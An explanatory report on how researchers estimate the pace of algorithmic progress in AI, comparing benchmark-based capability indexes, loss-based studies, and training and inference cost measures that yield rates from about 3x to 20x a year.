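Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The two are equally difficult on the ECI, but when a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year, that would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

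### How well loss predicts task scores

The choice between loss and task scores would matter less if loss reliably predicted task scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues cite two relevant studies. David Owen found in 2024 that benchmark performance is moderately predictable from training compute, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that the predictability depends on how the benchmark is scored.

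A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options, which its loss on the right answer does not measure. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of three wrong options 20%, so it answers correctly. A second model gives the right option 45% but one of the wrong options 50%. Its loss on the right answer is lower (0.80 instead of 0.92), but it gets the question wrong.

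Loss and task scores also gave different rankings in the 2026 experiment that retrained seven model recipes on seven datasets. The GPT-NeoX recipe reached a lower loss than GPT-2's on held-out educational web text, but did worse on the ten tests at the largest budget. Noise in the test scores could explain this.

Loss and task scores disagree more in their trends for 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but there was no comparable acceleration at the capability frontier. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, compared with the line's prediction of about 168, which put it roughly five months ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the score as above the earlier trend.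 This comparison is rough, because scores shift as Epoch AI refits the index and the loss figures cover a single company. But it suggests that a rate based on loss can't simply be treated as a rate for task performance.

### One scale from 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around the short life of individual tests by joining them into one scale. Its formula resembles those used to grade students who sat different exams:

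score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. An old model and a new one can be linked through the scores of a middle model that took the same easy test as the old one and the same hard test as the new one.

The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on large values. Stretching or shifting the scale would not change the predictions, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

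The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume a trend over time. Frontier capability nevertheless rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When the researchers repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the scores about as well as the S-curve.

They also tested whether developers had inflated the scale by training for particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22). The test does not rule out a meaningful effect, because 0.12 units is equivalent to a doubling of training compute under the paper's own estimate of the return to compute. Constant inflation would not change the rate of progress, but growing inflation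 would make it look too fast.

### Why one dataset gives 6× and 20×

To turn capability into a rate, the paper divides the yearly gain in capability at fixed compute by k, the return to compute within three families of Llama models. In the main model, the yearly reduction in compute is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The units of the scale are arbitrary, but they cancel in the division. The scale does need to be evenly spaced, because if a unit at the top represents a larger step in compute than a unit at the bottom, no single k can be right for both.

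The paper gives a range of 1× to 50× a year, which combines the intervals for the three families: 1× to 10×, 2× to 10×, and 7× to 50×. Each family's interval reflects uncertainty in the gain at fixed compute but not in k, which is estimated from only four models per family.

The paper's ordinary regression gives 20× a year because it has both a larger gain at fixed compute (0.37 units a year) and a lower return to compute (about 0.12). The larger gain alone would raise the estimate from 6× to 9×, and the lower return alone would raise it to 11×.

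The main model is better designed, because the regression has to separate compute from time. But the Llama 3.1 family also has a return of about 0.12, so the higher rate can't be dismissed as a product of the regression alone.

### The Bayesian version of the index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the ECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which gives a distribution of plausible values for each capability instead of one best estimate. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

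The new statistical model estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence. It also assumes smaller errors near the ends of the scale. In Epoch AI's formula, the spread at an expected score of 97% is about a third of the spread at 50%, so a five-point error counts for much more at 97%. An AI model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where tests distinguish best between models.

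The formula cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on these arbitrary cut-offs. Changing 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly alter the score but would make the remaining error ten times smaller, and the formula responds to the proportional change in error.

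The revision does little to settle the rate of algorithmic progress. The index still uses no data on compute or dates, so converting it into a rate requires an estimate of how much capability increases with compute, which is the main source of disagreement between the 6× and 20× figures. The revision does let researchers carry the uncertainty in the capability scores through to the final rate, whereas the 2025 intervals left that uncertainty out.

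The index still describes each model with one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. One unit on the 2025 scale is about 24 index points, so at the 2025 return to compute, the six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering corresponds to a four- to five-fold difference in training compute. Efficiency estimates for the same model could therefore differ several-fold depending on whether they are based on mathematics or software.

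### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b avoids some of these statistics because the two models used about the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI converted the difference in their MMLU scores into compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and estimated algorithmic progress at 2× to 5× a year.

Over the roughly 5.2 years between the two releases, those rates compound to total gains of about 40× and 4,000×, so the estimate depends heavily on the uncertain conversion from score to compute. The comparison also mixes pretraining with post-training, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and the models used for the conversion are not.

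The capability scale allows a rough check. The Rosetta Stone paper puts a version of GPT-3 at 1.01, while gpt-oss-20b scores just below GPT-4.5 on the ECI, or about 2.05 on the paper's scale. With a return to compute of 0.168, the difference between the two scores implies a gain of about 3.3× a year. The highest and lowest returns among the Llama families give 2.7× and 5.3×. These figures match the MMLU range well, but gpt-oss-20b's ECI score is uncertain, and the bottom of its 90% interval would give a rate of about 2×.

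### Comparing the published rates

Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI collects the main estimates. The table reproduces its figures for the estimates that cover only or mostly pretraining.

| Study | Measure of performance | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3× (2× to 40×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main model | 38 benchmarks | 6× (2× to 50×) |
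| The same, direct comparison of models | 38 benchmarks | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| The same, ordinary regression | 38 benchmarks | 20× (7× to 40×) |
| Scher, median | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× |

The essay's lower limit of 2× for the main model is higher than the 1× in the paper itself, which would mean no progress.

Only the first study uses loss, so the table can't isolate the effect of the performance measure. The time-horizon study measures what models can do and still gets about 3×. The three estimates from the 38 benchmarks use the same capability scores but differ more than threefold. The choice of method alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 3× and 6×.

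The period studied matters at least as much. The loss data run from 2012 to 2023, while the main benchmark data start in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. If compute grew 5× a year throughout and the return to compute stayed at 0.168, algorithmic progress would have been 1.6× a year in the first period and 12× in the second. Doubling the growth in capability has such a large effect because most of the first period's growth came from compute.

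The evidence for a break in the trend is fairly good but not conclusive. The paper's method for detecting accelerations wrongly found one in 38% of simulations that had none, and the observed speed-up was just under the method's twofold threshold. With later data, Epoch AI again found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 index points a year, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The assumption that compute grew steadily is also only approximately true.

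Much of the acceleration may be due to post-training, which a study of pretraining loss excludes by design. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the leading non-reasoning models before and since. At the 2025 return on compute, the seven-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 equals the gain from about a fivefold increase in training compute.

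Gains like this one may not recur every year. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a single gain of about 10×. This multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2 if spread over two years, but by only 1.6 if spread over five. A short dataset that contains such a jump will therefore show much faster progress than a long one. The only yearly figure for post-training in Ho's table is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

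Better-targeted data can also raise task scores more than it lowers loss on Wikipedia articles. Epoch AI cites researcher Beren Millidge's argument that developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. If a model trained on such text is better at mathematics in general, the gain is real progress that older loss benchmarks would largely fail to measure. If it is better only at questions in the style of the test, its score overstates progress. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

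The problem may be worse for open models. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. The training compute of open models is also the easiest to estimate, so studies of efficiency tend to include many of them.

Distillation is a weaker explanation for the gap, because the main Rosetta Stone estimate excludes known distilled models and is still 6×. The estimate may still include some undisclosed cases. For example, Ho thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

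Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10× a year (2× to 50×). He bases it on several flawed methods that roughly agree, on cases such as gpt-oss-20b, and on statements from AI companies. He tests the figure against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks do not look that different. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the difference, along with innovations that save more compute at larger scales, but he is not convinced that the numbers add up.

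## Counting cost in operations, time or money

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count the operations needed to train a model, but developers pay for chips by the hour. The cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform in an hour if it were never idle. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip actually reaches. Better algorithms, software and chips can lower the cost. Hernandez and Brown observed in 2020 that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply together.

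Suppose a new method needs a third as many operations as the old one. It runs on a new chip that is 2.8 times as fast and costs twice as much per hour, so each dollar buys 1.4 times as much hardware speed. Better software also raises utilization from 0.30 to 0.40.

| | Old run | New run | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 3× |
| Peak operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8× |
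| Utilization | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33× |
| Chip-hours | 2,780 | 248 | 11.2× |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $4 | 0.5× |
| Cost | $5,560 | $992 | 5.6× |

The cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 × 1.33, or 5.6. Using 5.6× or 11.2× as the estimate of algorithmic progress would wrongly include gains from better chips.

These measures also diverge in real training runs. When Karpathy matched GPT-2 at a 600th of the cost, the training time fell only 56-fold, from 168 hours to 3, on a smaller number of newer chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software optimizations, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. If so, the number of operations fell about 40-fold, or 1.7× a year. The split is only a plausibility check. One reader doubted that optimizations could have contributed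 as much as 10×, partly because OpenAI used Google's TPUs, which tend to run closer to their peak speed than Nvidia's chips.

### Where the units disagree

FlashAttention raises utilization by moving less data to and from a chip's slower memory, so it saves time and money but hardly any operations. Byrnes cites a threefold speed-up for some training setups and less for others. A reader replied that the 3× applies to the attention step, and that the rest of a transformer already runs fairly efficiently. If attention took 30% of the training time, tripling its speed would speed up the whole run by only 1.25×.

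Gains in utilization also have a ceiling. A developer who starts at 30% can gain at most 3.3×. Another reader of the post collected published figures for large runs: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 (on a single chip), 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. These differ by less than a factor of 2 and show no clear trend. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilization from falling as clusters grew.

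That work is easy to count twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company runs its chips at 60% utilization, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time on communication. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%, which the company could call a 1.5× algorithmic gain. An outsider who multiplied that gain by the growth in the number of chips would overstate the growth of effective compute, because utilization is no higher than it was at the start.

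Lower-precision arithmetic leaves the number of operations unchanged but lets a chip perform them faster, which raises peak speed in the formula. An H100, for example, can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The 39% for Llama 4 is relative to the 16-bit peak, and the same speed would be about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Whether to credit the gain to hardware or algorithms is partly a matter of convention, because chip designers have to support the format and researchers have to make training work with it.

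Mixture-of-experts models use fewer operations but more memory. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks, plus one that every token uses, yet the chips have to store all of them. Moving tokens between sub-networks on different chips also takes time. The saving in money is therefore usually smaller than the saving in operations, especially when running the model on a small scale.

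Methods that suit parallel chips can reduce spending by a larger factor than they reduce operations. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM must process them one at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a 7.9× gap in operations between the two at its easier target. If the transformer ran at 40% utilization and the LSTM at 10%, the gap in chip-hours would be about 32×.

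Peak speed is a particularly poor guide to how well chips run trained models, so Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing speed. A researcher who used peak speed alone to adjust a fall in prices for better hardware could wrongly credit some of that difference to algorithms.

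### Costs outside the final run

Counts of operations, chip-hours or dollars usually cover only the final training run, but developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. If these cost four times as much as the final run, a method that halves the final run's cost would reduce the total by only 10%. The total could even rise if finding that method took more experiments.

For a distilled model, the usual count also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher, BERT. If a developer had trained BERT only to produce DistilBERT, the total would be 103% of BERT's compute. If the developer had produced ten such models from BERT, the total would average 13% of BERT's compute per model.

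### Training a model and running it

Running a model involves no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters each token uses. The compute needed for an answer therefore depends on model size and answer length, while training compute (6ND) depends on model size and the amount of training text, D. Developers can reduce one by increasing the other.

Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 23 billion parameters matches Gopher's loss after training on 1.2 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to do the same. Training the smaller model would take about 1.3 times as many operations, but running it would take 2.3 times fewer per token. Switching to it would therefore count as a 2.3× efficiency gain in a study of operations at inference and as a decline in a study of training operations, even though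 the switch requires no new algorithm.

The number of tokens used also affects the cost of reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering. In a comparison by Epoch AI, reaching the same score on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens at first and 5 million eight months later. The cost fell only about threefold, so the average price per token must have nearly tripled.

### The Price of Progress

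Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of running models falls at a fixed level of performance. They recovered old prices from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest listed provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

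ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

where price is the cost of running the whole test, t is the date in years, and logit(score) is the log-odds of a right answer. The price for a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

Their main sample excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. In it, prices fell by about 5× a year on GPQA Diamond and 12× on a mock version of the mathematics competition AIME, which they summarise as 5× to 10×. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7×, but with only 13 data points the interval was wide enough to include no fall in price.

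They took two steps to estimate algorithmic progress from prices. First, they kept only open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should hold prices close to costs. Then they removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The table gives the yearly reductions with 90% confidence intervals.

| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best combinations of price and score, all models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
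| The same, open models only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| The same, with hardware removed | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Every open model, with hardware removed | 0.85× (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9× (1.0 to 3.6) |

The third row is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 3× a year.

The choice of hardware correction changes the estimate little. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so they multiply by 0.7, which is equivalent to dividing by 1.43. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, however, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.6×. In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5× a year, which would give 3.1×.

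The step from all models to open ones is less reliable. It barely changes the result for science but reduces the result for mathematics by a factor of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition lowering the profit margins on closed models, but closed models may also have become efficient at mathematics faster than open ones.

The choice of sample affects the estimate most. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by less than the hardware correction. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means that the 3× a year estimate describes the cheapest models at each level of performance, where lucky results and unusually low prices also have the most influence.

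The rate of progress also varied with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger or reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the regression held the cost of the test fixed.

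### The plunging price of thought

In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell faster, by 47% a quarter or 13× a year. For each date, the study finds the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches the score. These minimum costs form a frontier for each score, which falls as models improve and prices drop.

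The cost of matching a score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75× a year, but two years later falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Costs also fell more slowly on game-based puzzles (7× to 10× a year) than on mathematics (16× to 19×). The decline can be abrupt. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

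In Roodman and Bye's main example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. (The release date they give for o3, 31 January, is when the smaller o3-mini was released.) But PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut Luna's input price by 80% in the summer of 2026. If the $0.0004 reflects a cut of that size, the fall would have been about 145-fold at the original price. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna or accepted a lower margin, and the price alone does not show which.

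Prices also reflect subsidies, as a reader of the Epoch AI summary objected. AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. If hardware contributed 1.4× a year and the ratio of price to cost halved, only 4.6× of the 13× would remain. That remainder would include any gains from shifting to smaller models that were trained for longer or learned from larger ones.

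A price index for the whole market gives a much slower rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted list prices per token to a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. Most of the gap from 13× probably comes from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers models at every price, while Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which also reflects savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to estimate whether the price per completed task fell, but the result was inconclusive, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's frontier.

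The average price that customers pay can fall because they switch to weaker models, even if no model becomes cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak in March. But the share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45%.

### Three estimates near 3× a year

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for training falls by about 3× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found about the same rate for running models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4× a year in 2025. Byrnes argues that these similar numbers do not confirm one another. He thinks the training estimate mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. He suspects that Amodei's guess counts some gains twice, since Amodei's description includes running models more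 efficiently on the hardware.

Byrnes accepts the 3× for running costs but attributes most of it to distillation. A reader replied that distillation should give only a one-time gain, because afterwards the small models improve as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes answered that a better teacher lets developers make the student smaller. A 40-billion-parameter student of a new model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one, so running costs keep falling as long as the teachers improve. The reader accepted this for students of a fixed size but regarded it as largely an improvement in data. If Byrnes is right, the fall in running costs depends on developers continuing to train better and possibly more expensive teachers, and the cost of that training would not be included in a study of running costs.

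One reader questioned Byrnes's categories, arguing that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. Another pointed out that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate, not the rate for the past seven years. Byrnes changed the wording but still reads Amodei's description as implying a total gain of at least 3,000× over that period.

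Tadepalli nevertheless treats the similar rates for training and running as agreement. The paper's estimate of efficiency progress gives half the weight to the fall in the cost of running models and a sixth to each of three other measures. Pooling these measures makes sense if training efficiency is a good proxy for running efficiency, but the two can move in opposite directions, for example when a developer trains a smaller model for longer. The similar rates are also weak evidence of agreement because the intervals are wide (1.5× to 6.8× for running costs on GPQA Diamond, and 1.5× to 64× for training).

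### Choosing a unit

Operations are the right unit for comparing algorithms and for setting legal thresholds in FLOP, since a faster chip does not change how many operations a model needs. A company with a fixed set of chips should count chip-hours, because it benefits from better utilization and lower precision as well as from needing fewer operations.

Money is the better unit for predicting who can afford a training run. A developer copying a known method may pay for little beyond the final run, while one who has to invent the method must also pay for the experiments.

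AI adoption depends more on the price of completed work than on the price of a token. Another reader of the Epoch AI summary pointed out that the price of completed work includes retries, checking and human approval, and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13× a year.

A central question in the debate about whether AI research could accelerate itself is how many automated AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. That depends on the operations and memory needed per task, so the estimate must exclude hardware prices and profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year comes closest, but it is based on exam questions, which take far fewer steps than a research project.
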